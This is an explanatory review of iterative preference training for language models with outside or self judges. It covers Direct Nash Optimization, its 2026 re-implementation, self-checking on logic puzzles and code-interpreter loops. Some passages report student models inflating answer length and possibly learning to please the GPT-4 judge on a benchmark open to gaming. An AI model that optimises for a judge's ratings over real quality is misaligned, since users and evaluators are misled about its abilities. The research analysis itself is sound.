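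Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD makes the last student converge as well. In each round the opponent is a mixture of the current student and the initial model, which keeps pulling the student back towards the initial model. The student reaches the equilibrium of a slightly different game that penalises distance from the initial model. Theorists have since looked for other ways to avoid averaging. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for converting a learning rule whose average converges into one whose last round does, for a large family of games. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-round convergence for a simple form of self-play, but also identifies a possible instability, which its proposed algorithm is designed to reduce.

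Rosset and colleagues consider it unrealistic to deploy a mixture of the models from every round, so they keep the one that does best on validation data. This choice is sensible, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

### From the theory to a training run

The exact method trains the student to reproduce the size of the oracle's preference. For two answers with rewards 0.78 and 0.40, the target is $\sigma(0.38) = 0.59$, so the student should favour the better answer only moderately. These targets resemble CREAM's softened labels, except that the softening is specific to each pair. Computing exact win rates would take too many comparisons, so the practical version uses DPO, which sets every target to 1.

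Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true target cannot exceed $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying both the rewards and $\eta$ by the same constant, which moves the targets closer to 1 without changing the ideal student. With a constant of 10, the target in the example becomes 0.98. A large constant makes the theoretical error bound worse, so they keep the constant moderate by training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

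Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and also measured gains, but they point out a weakness in this step. The training run measures differences in quality on a six-point scale, and a large gap in points isn't necessarily a large gap in win rate. They conclude that the practical algorithm doesn't inherit the guarantees.

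The student was Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft had built from Mistral 7B by supervised training. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and Rosset and colleagues divided its roughly 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. A round had four steps:

1. The student writes five answers to each prompt. A gold response from GPT-4 Turbo joins them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo sees all six answers side by side and gives each a score out of six, with a short justification.
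3. An answer that scores 5 or 6 can be the better half of a preference pair. The worse half must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the better answer is the student's.
4. DPO trains the student for one pass over these pairs, with the current student as the reference model. The training set also includes old pairs, equal to at most 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that.

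The scoring prompt is adapted from the one Yuan and colleagues used for self-rewarding, but it adds an explicit test of correctness. An answer gets the fifth point only if it is entirely correct, with no made-up facts, and the sixth only if it is also concise.

Suppose the gold response scores 5 and the student's answers score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The best student answer forms pairs with all five other responses, including the gold one. The student answer that scored 5 forms pairs with the three below it, and the gold response forms pairs with only the lowest two. The student's answers win eight of these ten pairs. Rosset and colleagues chose a smaller margin for student answers because the gold responses rarely scored below 5, and this choice affects which pairs the student learns from.

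Replaying old pairs helps keep the student model from returning to earlier bad behavior. But GPT-4 doesn't rescore those pairs, so any errors in its original scores are reused in training.

The scoring also removes much of what the theory was meant to add, because labels based on scores always fit a consistent order for any one prompt and can't form a cycle. Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4's side-by-side scoring a "best-effort general preference model", and it lets the competing answers influence each score. But the resulting algorithm is iterative DPO with a strong judge and carefully chosen pairs, so its results are not evidence that handling cyclic preferences helps.

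### The controlled comparisons

Rosset and colleagues compared DNO with several other ways of training the same student on UltraFeedback. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Training | Win rate | LC win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 6.99% | 10.76% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 7.96% | 11.62% | 1,420 | 6.92 |
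| DPO on a fixed dataset | 18.22% | 19.49% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN | 16.13% | 16.18% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO with only teacher-preferred pairs | 19.21% | 21.61% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| Full DNO | 24.97% | 22.59% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

Imitation alone helped little, even though the student copied one of the best models available. Training on the contrast between better and worse answers helped much more, and including fresh answers from the student helped further. DPO made four passes over all the prompts in the fixed dataset, while DNO sampled answers to each prompt only once.

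SPIN, introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, has no judge. It always treats the target answer in the dataset as the winner and the student's own answer as the loser. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training stops only when the student's answers have the same distribution as the targets, and they acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance. In their experiment, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains in each round.

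In the version that Rosset and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo's gold response always counted as the winner. This rule is reasonable while the student is weak, but it does harm once the student sometimes writes the better answer, because training then makes that answer less likely. Training only on pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred the gold response avoided this mistake and raised the LC win rate from 16.18% to 21.61%, with far fewer pairs. Both methods used the same gold responses, so the difference is the paper's closest measure of how much the oracle's verdicts add to the teacher's text.

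Full DNO also includes pairs in which a student answer wins, which Rosset and colleagues consider essential. Its raw win rate is almost six points higher than that of the version that uses only teacher-preferred pairs. Its length-controlled win rate is only one point higher, a difference too small to be reliable for a single run on 805 instructions, and the two versions score practically the same on MT-Bench. Most of the apparent advantage of including pairs the student wins therefore came with longer answers.

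Rosset and colleagues also tested whether the order of training matters. They pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the original student on them in one pass. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 18.28%, well below full DNO, so the pairs alone weren't enough to reproduce the result on that benchmark. But the same model had the highest MT-Bench score in the comparison, 7.70. Rosset and colleagues give more weight to AlpacaEval because MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

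They also tested whether it helps to train only on pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality. One pass of DPO on about 63,000 existing pairs gave a win rate of 9.60%. Removing the pairs whose answers GPT-4 had scored less than one point apart left 42,000, and training on these gave 11.60%.

### When the student outscores its teacher

As the student improved, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the gold response more often.

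| Training data for | Student's average score | Gold response's average score | Student answers (of 5) scoring above the gold response | Pairs where gold beats student | Pairs where student beats gold | Pairs of two student answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.46 | 4.99 | 0.49 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| Round 2 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 1.22 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| Round 3 | 5.25 | 4.59 | 1.90 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

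The share of pairs in which the student beats its teacher rose from 7% to 19% and then to 64%. The final share is high partly because five student answers compete with one gold response and need a smaller margin to win, so it doesn't show that the student had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo. In the last round, an average of fewer than two of the five answers scored above the gold response, and the finished student won only about a quarter of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

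GPT-4 Turbo's gold responses were fixed in advance, but their average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59. Rosset and colleagues couldn't tell whether the drop was harmless. Tsai and colleagues saw the same decline and gave two possible reasons. Each round uses different prompts, which may be harder, and a gold response may look worse beside stronger competitors.

The original data favour the second explanation, at least in part. The run with only teacher-preferred pairs had the same number of prompts in each round as full DNO and apparently used the same split. Its gold responses averaged 4.77 and 4.87 in the last two rounds, compared with 4.62 and 4.59 in full DNO. Harder prompts can't explain a difference between two runs on the same prompts. So an oracle with fixed weights can still score on a shifting scale when it sees answers side by side. The comparisons within a prompt may remain sound,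 but the average scores are a poor measure of progress.

### Ten times more prompts

In the largest run, Rosset and colleagues used 600,000 prompts from several datasets and trained for six rounds, with about 100,000 prompts in each.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 10.76% | 8.96% | 14.61% | 21.81% | 22.93% | 32.06% | 33.05% |
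| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

The student's final LC win rate of 33% was the best for any model of its size at the time, and higher than that of an older version of GPT-4. The LC win rate kept rising for longer than in the self-judged runs with small models, most of which peaked by the third round. The raw win rate fell from 34.98% to 34.38% in the last round, so the loop may have been close to stalling.

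On MT-Bench, by contrast, the score peaked in the second round and finished only 0.09 above where it began. AlpacaEval is the larger benchmark, but it compares the student's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, the same model that guided the training. The student may have learned to write better answers, to write answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, or both.

GPT-4's judging was also the main expense. Rosset and colleagues estimate that it cost about $34,000 a round, compared with about $6,000 for sampling from the student. Over six rounds, the two come to roughly $240,000, not including the gold responses or the training itself, which they describe as the cheapest step.

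### Long answers, weaker arithmetic and lasting errors

The student's answers grew from an average of 162 words to 671 after the first round on UltraFeedback, then fell to 361 after the second. The growth came even though the scoring prompt rewards concise answers. Rosset and colleagues regard the jump as wasted effort in pursuit of a misleading signal and say they want better ways to control it.

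One of the paper's examples shows what the extra words can be. Asked when the Earth will run out of fresh water, the starting student explained the water cycle in one paragraph. The first-round student added statistics and recommendations, gave two conclusions, and ended with a list of references and four notes about the limits of its answer. By the third round, the answer was short again and more specific than the original.

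The student also got worse at mathematics, with its accuracy on GSM8K falling from 63.5% to 57.2% after the first round, then to 56.2% and 54.2%. Its average over six standard benchmarks still rose, from 65.2% to 67.5%, mainly because of gains on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model had lost accuracy on GSM8K too, so replacing the self-judge with GPT-4 didn't prevent such losses. The SPIN run lost even more, ending at 44.8%. All these loops trained mostly on general requests, and judging the answers can't preserve a skill that the training prompts seldom test.

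Using a fixed oracle doesn't correct past annotation errors either. Rosset and colleagues warn that these errors carry over from one round to the next, and that the only remedy is to "roll back" to the round that introduced them.

### The missing comparison with a self-judge

Rosset and colleagues compare their 7-billion-parameter student, which reached a win rate of 24.97%, with the 70-billion-parameter self-rewarding model, which judged its own outputs and reached 20.44%. They attribute the difference at least partly to GPT-4's better judgments.

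The two experiments differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. The students had different base models and supervised training, and only DNO used gold responses from GPT-4 Turbo. DNO used prompts from UltraFeedback, while the self-rewarding experiment used Open Assistant and generated prompts, although Rosset and colleagues say that both studies used UltraFeedback. The DNO student also had three rounds of DPO, one more than the self-rewarding model.

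In the controlled comparisons, every method that used preferences got them from GPT-4. Orca-2.5 did not judge its own answers in any run, and no run removed the gold responses while keeping GPT-4 as the judge. The results show that a loop with a strong teacher and a strong judge can improve a small model's win rate for several rounds. Measuring how much of that improvement depends on the judge would require repeating the run with the same prompts and gold responses, but with Orca-2.5 scoring its own answers.

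## The 2026 re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

In November 2026 Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of DNO, the first they knew of. They removed the gold responses while keeping the outside judge, which Rosset and colleagues had not tried. Neither group ran a self-judge. Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments in the second half of 2024 at Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, so the models are old for a 2026 paper.

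The students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. As in 2024, each trained for three rounds, using a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts in each round, with five student answers and one gold response per prompt. Tsai and colleagues changed one pairing rule, allowing the smaller margin of one point only when a student answer beat the gold response.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, scored all the answers and judged the final evaluation. The opponents in that evaluation were GPT-4o itself and GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval normally uses a different judge and baseline, so these win rates aren't comparable with the 2024 figures. The table shows results against GPT-4o, with lengths in characters.

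| | Llama: LC win rate | Llama: raw win rate | Llama: length | Mistral: LC win rate | Mistral: raw win rate | Mistral: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

Both students improved in every round on both measures. Against the older GPT-4, Llama's LC win rate also rose steadily, from 49.6% to 70.2%, but Mistral's levelled off at about 38% after the second round.

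DPO on UltraFeedback's original answers reached only 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral against GPT-4o. This comparison favors the loop, because those answers came from models from 2023 or earlier, while the loop used gold responses and verdicts from GPT-4o.

### How strong the oracle has to be

A three-round run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the gold responses and half to score the answers. It lasted 35 to 45 hours, with sampling and training on four A100 GPUs. An open judge would let developers score answers without a commercial model, so Tsai and colleagues repeated the runs using a larger open-weight model from each student's own family as the judge. They used Llama 3.1 70B for Llama and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 for Mistral.

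With Mistral Large as judge, Llama reached an LC win rate of 40.1% and Mistral 16.3%, which were 62% and 82% of the gains they made with GPT-4o as judge. By raw win rate, both kept about 94% of those gains. Mistral made all its progress in the first round, when its LC win rate reached 16.4%. It fell to 14.3% in the second round and returned to 16.3% in the third. Mistral Large formatted its scores less consistently than GPT-4o, but nobody counted its unusable replies, so it isn't clear whether they caused the stall.

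No one recorded which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. If GPT-4o wrote them, the students still learned from its text and only the verdicts changed, but if the open models did, the gold responses changed too. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage as oracle because it judged the evaluation, and a judge tends to favour students trained on its own output.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, better isolates the effect of the judge's verdicts. Five language models judged the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a student with DPO on each judge's labels. The students' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

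Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used no judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They paired answers from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on these pairs averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks. The same student averaged 63.0 when trained on the *Tulu 3* preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked winners among answers from much stronger models. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and the student averaged 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels for those pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) later used the size-rule approach for its preference training.

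A single training step can therefore work with labels that are right on average. A loop is harder because all the student's answers come from one model, so a rule based on model size can't rank them. The runs with open judges are better evidence for loops, and they suggest that the oracle can be well below the best available. They don't show how much weaker it could be, since both judges were far larger than their students.

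### Taking the pipeline apart

Tsai and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Llama, with GPT-4o as judge and three rounds per run. These runs used a separate configuration, so the full procedure scores slightly differently here. The run without replay of old pairs started from a student with extra supervised training, and the table includes a matched comparison for it.

| Variant | LC, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | LC, against older GPT-4 | Raw, against older GPT-4 | Length |
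|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 55.4% | 66.2% | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 50.3% | 66.8% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs where GPT-4o prefers the gold response | 38.0% | 38.6% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 4,802 |
| Supervised training, then full procedure | 44.9% | 45.1% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 4,342 |
| Supervised training, then no replay | 35.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 67.5% | 2,489 |

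The run without gold responses comes closest to separating GPT-4o's effect as a judge from its effect as a teacher. Llama started at an LC win rate of 31.7%. It gained 5.3 points when GPT-4o only judged its answers, and 12.2 points when GPT-4o also supplied a gold response. Judging alone produced less than half of the full gain in LC win rate, but most of the gain in raw win rate (5.4 of 6.3 points).

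A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why it hurts to let the gold response always win. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the better answers in the training pairs and $\pi_l$ that of the worse ones. If the two are drawn independently for each prompt, the student that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

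When the teacher always wins, $\pi_w$ is the teacher. The losing answers come from the current student, which is also the reference model, so $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same. With $\beta = 1$ they cancel, and the best possible student is a copy of the teacher. The run used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to the tenth power, so training exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the student. The oracle's verdicts have no influence in either case, even where the student wrote the better answer.

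Pan and colleagues also found that better winning answers consistently improved the student, while the quality of the losing answers mattered little. The margin tests are consistent with this. Tsai and colleagues required the winner to outscore the loser by at least one, two, three, four or five points. Across these settings, the losers' average score fell from 3.70 to 0.92, but the winners' average stayed near 5.8 to 6.0 and the LC win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Geng and colleagues likewise found that gains levelled off once the average difference in quality reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

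The strictest margin left 1,815 pairs and the loosest left 148,764, so most of the pairs added no measurable benefit. Every run used a margin, so it is unclear whether the filtering that helped in 2024 would have helped here.

The number of student answers per prompt also made little difference. The LC win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% with one, three, five or seven answers. The run with one answer scored 44.9%, although it had about a tenth as many pairs as the run with five. It had no pairs of two student answers, because a single answer can only be paired with the gold response.

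Replay seemed to matter most. Without it, the LC win rate was 9.9 points lower than in the matched run. The raw win rate was 3.5 points lower, which is only about 1.4 standard errors. Replay is meant to prevent old bad habits from returning, but Tsai and colleagues didn't check the answers for this.

### How much depends on the length adjustment

Removing the gold responses lowered the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o by 6.9 points, but the raw win rate by less than one point. Against the older GPT-4, the raw win rate rose. The same pattern holds for the rule that the gold response always wins. Most of the evidence for these two components therefore depends on the length adjustment.

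The adjustment can differ greatly between models whose answers are about equally long. The run with three student answers per prompt, which kept the gold responses, produced answers averaging 2,700 characters, almost the same as the run without gold responses. Their raw win rates were also nearly equal, at 41.4% and 40.9%, but their LC win rates were 46.0% and 37.0%.

This can happen because Dubois and colleagues fit the effect of length separately for each model. The adjustment takes wins away from a model that wins mainly when its answer is longer than the opponent's, but not from one whose longer answers do no better than its shorter ones. The gold responses were short, averaging between about 1,100 and 1,450 characters, so they may have taught the student to write good short answers. In that case, the LC difference is a real improvement that the raw win rate does not show.

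It could also be an artefact. The LC win rate was higher than the raw one in the full procedure, although that run had the longest answers in the table. For a model that usually writes more than its opponent, this means extra length was associated with losing. Answers that ramble until they reach the length limit would produce this pattern, and the length adjustment would then offset part of the losses they cause. In the main Llama run, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the limit.

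*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out another weakness. The regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has both. Mistral's answers averaged 7,506 characters by the end, so few of them may have been short.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares LC win rates with human choices. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's only 11% of the time, but the LC win rate was 35%. When the answers were written to be of higher quality, people preferred them 67% of the time, but the LC win rate was 49%. The raw win rate was within about five points of the human one for both kinds of answer. The gaps between the LC and human win rates aren't all errors, because people may also like longer answers and the adjustment is meant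 to remove the effect of length. But they are larger than the differences between the DNO variants.

Implementation details can also change the LC win rate as much as removing a component does. The margin tests used their own scripts and capped training steps. Their run with a two-point margin, the same margin as in the full procedure, also kept the gold responses but scored 37.7%, compared with 43.9% for the full procedure. Each configuration ran only once, so nobody knows how much of that gap is chance.

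The ablations are at best suggestive evidence that the gold responses and replay improve the answers. Matched-length comparisons, which Tsai and colleagues recommend, would help settle whether they do.

### Falling scores for unchanged answers

The gold responses were fixed in advance, as in 2024, and their average score again fell as the students improved.

| Answers for | Llama run: gold | Llama run: student | Mistral run: gold | Mistral run: student |
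|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4.86 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 3.48 |
| Round 2 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.63 | 3.93 |
| Round 3 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.66 | 4.13 |

In each run, about a third of the narrowing in the gap between the student's scores and the gold scores came from the gold scores falling. As in 2024, they could have fallen because the prompts were harder or because the gold answers were scored beside stronger ones, and Tsai and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

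Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) notes that a judge may rate the same answer differently depending on which other examples it has seen. But in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), GPT-4o gave text passages similar relevance scores whether it rated them in a batch or one at a time, though batch scores were slightly higher for passages at the start and end. The gold response always came last, which may have raised its score a little, but a constant position can't explain a decline.

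The drop in gold scores in the second round looks more like the effect of harder prompts than of stronger competing answers. The gold scores fell by 0.44 in the Llama run and 0.40 in the Mistral run, although Llama's own average had risen by 1.15 and Mistral's by only 0.45. If stronger competition were the main cause, the difference between the two drops should have been larger. This assumes that both runs divided the prompts in the same way. The 2024 data suggest instead that gold responses are scored relative to the answers beside them, so both causes may contribute. Scoring the same gold responses again beside the first-round answers would separate the two effects.

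The cause matters for training, because only answers that score at least 5 can be the preferred answer in a pair. If GPT-4o lowers a gold response's score to 4 because of the other responses it is scored alongside, the student no longer trains on that response as the preferred answer.

The scores are also a poor way to compare students. In the first round, GPT-4o gave Mistral a higher average score than Llama, although Mistral's raw win rate was 5.5% and Llama's was 35.5%. This may be partly because the scoring prompt rewards concise answers and Mistral's averaged only 806 characters.

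### What survives of the 2024 claims

The re-implementation reproduces the central result of 2024, with several rounds under a fixed external judge raising the win rate of two more student models. The three pairing rules also rank in the same order on the LC measure as in 2024, though letting student answers win added 5.9 LC points here and only one in 2024.

Rosset and colleagues also claimed that the method helps a student improve "even over a strong teacher". Llama had overtaken its teacher by the third round, according to GPT-4o's training scores. In the final evaluation, it won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, a result indistinguishable from parity that doesn't show Llama was ahead. But a student can outscore its judge. After training on Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70B model on three of the four win rates, with answers that were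 70% longer.

Answers grew longer again, and the problem was worse for Mistral, whose answers became more than five times as long. Tsai and colleagues didn't run standard benchmarks, so it isn't known whether these students also lost accuracy in arithmetic. They didn't test cyclic preferences either, so the original reason for the method remains without experimental support.

All the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment, on a benchmark known to be open to gaming. Neither people nor a judge from outside the GPT family rated the answers. Changing the learning rate alone moved the win rate against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, and the researchers may have chosen the rate using the same evaluation they report.

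The claim that better judgments produce a better student has only partial support. GPT-4o was clearly the better oracle for Llama by length-controlled (LC) win rate, but only slightly better by raw win rate. Neither student scored its own answers, so there is still no direct evidence that DNO needs an outside judge.

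## Knights and Knaves: self-checking compared with an exact answer key

The DNO experiments lacked a comparison with a self-judge. In June 2026, Qi, Baby and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, published one in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles instead of open-ended requests. They trained the same students in the same way, once on the students' own verdicts and once on verdicts from an answer key. Because the key never misjudges a final answer, the experiment shows how much accurate verdicts can add, which may be more than verdicts from an oracle such as GPT-4 would add.

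### The puzzle and the two judges

Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves." If she were a knight, her statement would be true and she would be a knave, which is impossible. So Anna is a knave and her statement is false, which makes Ben a knight. If a student answers "both are knaves," the mistake is easy to find, because Anna would then be a knave telling the truth. A puzzle with two people has four possible answers, and one with eight people has 256.

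One model solves the puzzles and checks the solutions, using a different prompt for each role. It writes eight answers to each puzzle and checks each answer 16 times. In the main setting, an answer counts as right if at least 60% of the checks approve it and wrong if at least 60% reject it. Qi and colleagues discard answers that reach neither threshold. Right and wrong answers to the same puzzle form preference pairs for DPO. In the oracle condition, a program compares each answer with the true solution instead.

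In another version of the experiment, the student reads the checker's written criticism and revises its answer. When the checker rejects one answer and accepts the next, the two become a preference pair.

### One round with each judge

The student models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. An answer counted as correct only if it identified everyone correctly. The table shows accuracy after one round, using the best approval threshold for plain self-checking.

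| Judge | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| Self-checking | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Self-checking with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% | 19.4% |
| Answer key | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% | 30.6% |

Gemma 4B gained 9.7 points from its own verdicts and 15.6 from the answer key, so plain self-checking achieved 62% of the key's gain with no outside information about the answers. The share was only 16% for Qwen. Gemma 1B barely changed, and it got worse at three of the four thresholds.

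The 12-billion-parameter Gemma is a counterexample to the idea that a student needs an outside judge. With revision, it scored within 0.8 points of the student trained on the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance, and slightly higher on puzzles with six to eight people (27.5% against 27.0%). Qi and colleagues describe the overall result as 98.5% of oracle performance, but the untrained model was already at 89%. Revision achieved 87% of the gain that came from training on the key, and that gain was smaller for this model, at only 6.1 points. Nobody combined revision with the answer key, which might have raised the oracle's score as well.

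The small models differed in which answers they approved. Qi and colleagues took 100 answers from each, half of them correct. Gemma 4B approved 26 of the 50 correct answers and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. Gemma 1B approved 16 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so its approval was almost unrelated to correctness. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the 4B model approved 31 correct answers and only 9 wrong ones. It became a better judge as it became a better solver, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped, though the 1B model improved much less.

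Revision also requires a capable student model. One revision step corrected 27 of the 4B model's 41 wrong answers but made 12 of its 59 right answers wrong. For the 1B model, the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

### What later rounds added

Repeating plain self-checking on the same puzzles raised Gemma 4B's score from 40.7% after the first round to 43.3% after the second and 44.1% after the third. These three rounds improved it less than one round with the answer key. The third-round gain is doubtful because it appeared with only one of the four thresholds tried, and the other three left the model below its second-round score.

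Self-checking mostly made the student more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Over the three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 went from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues don't give pass@32 for the students trained on the answer key, so it is unclear whether exact verdicts helped them solve a wider range of puzzles.

A curriculum in which the student trained first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five, worked slightly better than repetition. The researchers changed the judge separately in each round, so these runs also show when accurate verdicts matter.

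| First round | Second round | Accuracy of Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Self-checking | 44.8% |
| Answer key | Self-checking | 48.0% |
| Self-checking | Answer key | 53.3% |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% |

When the answer key judged the second round, it made no difference which judge came first, so the student's earlier mistakes in judging did no lasting harm. When self-checking followed the key, it added at most 1.4 points, and at two of the four thresholds it lowered the score.

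The same thing happened without harder puzzles. One round with the key raised the student to 53.2% when it followed one self-judged round and to 52.6% when it followed two, compared with 46.6% from the key alone. Some of the difference may come from the additional round of training, since no run used the key twice on the easy puzzles.

Qi and colleagues use 53.3% as their main oracle figure and report a gap of roughly 8 to 13 points. But the 53.3% comes from two rounds, the second on harder puzzles, so only the curriculum result is directly comparable with it. Between matched runs, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

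### Ordinary reasoning problems

The gains were smaller when the students trained on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of mathematics and science questions. The benchmarks include TabMWP, a set of word problems based on tables.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH | TabMWP | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before | 89.2 | 75.8 | 53.7 | 84.5 | 31.0 |
| After self-checking | 89.0 | 77.4 | 55.1 | 87.4 | 33.2 |
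| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 90.2 | 73.5 | 49.7 | 91.9 | 18.1 |
| After self-checking | 90.6 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 92.3 | 17.6 |

Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs gave Gemma little further improvement and slightly lowered two of its scores. Gemma solved 93.8% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 32 attempts, so there was room for better selection. Qi and colleagues suspect that the self-judge could not distinguish sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended questions. They couldn't test this against an oracle, because many training questions require proofs or explanations that can't be graded with an answer key.

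### A closed loop in miniature

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, isolate the effect of outside evidence in a much simpler system with no language model. A search procedure takes the first eight bits of a sequence and searches 11,250 small candidate programs for the one that generated it. The researchers ran 14 cycles on each of 48 hidden programs.

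In the closed loop, the leading candidate program generated the next bit, and the search treated that bit as evidence. In the other two loops, the evidence was a true bit of the sequence, chosen at random in one loop and where the leading candidate programs disagreed most in the other.

| Evidence added in each cycle | Accuracy on the continuation | Programs recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured program's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
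| A true bit, chosen at random | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| A true bit, where candidates disagreed | 1.000 | 100% |

All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency didn't show which one was failing. The closed loop's result follows almost directly from its design, because a program can't contradict its own prediction and so the favoured program always survived. The open loops received up to 14 new bits of true data, and picking one program from 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits.

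This outside source was closer to a teacher than to a judge. With binary data, rejecting a 0 reveals that the answer is 1, so the two roles coincide. But rejecting a piece of advice about Paris reveals very little about what good advice would be. Zenil and colleagues use the experiment to support a much broader argument about the limits of language models, but a search over small programs can't settle that argument.

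### A program interpreter as the judge

An exact judge doesn't need human-written questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program returns the largest number in a list, the student may have to predict its output for the list 3, 1, 2, or find an input that produces 3. In the third kind of task, the student writes a program from examples. Python runs the code to check each answer. Any input that gives the right output is correct, and a written program is tested on examples that the student hasn't seen.

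Python also screens the tasks. A program must run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output when run twice. The model earns a reward for writing a task only if it solves that task sometimes but not always. The reward is then one minus its success rate, so a task it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. As in R-Zero, this pushes the tasks towards the limit of the model's ability. Unlike R-Zero's votes, Python's labels stay correct however hard the tasks become.

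The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 curated problems, reached 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. Larger Coder models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2.

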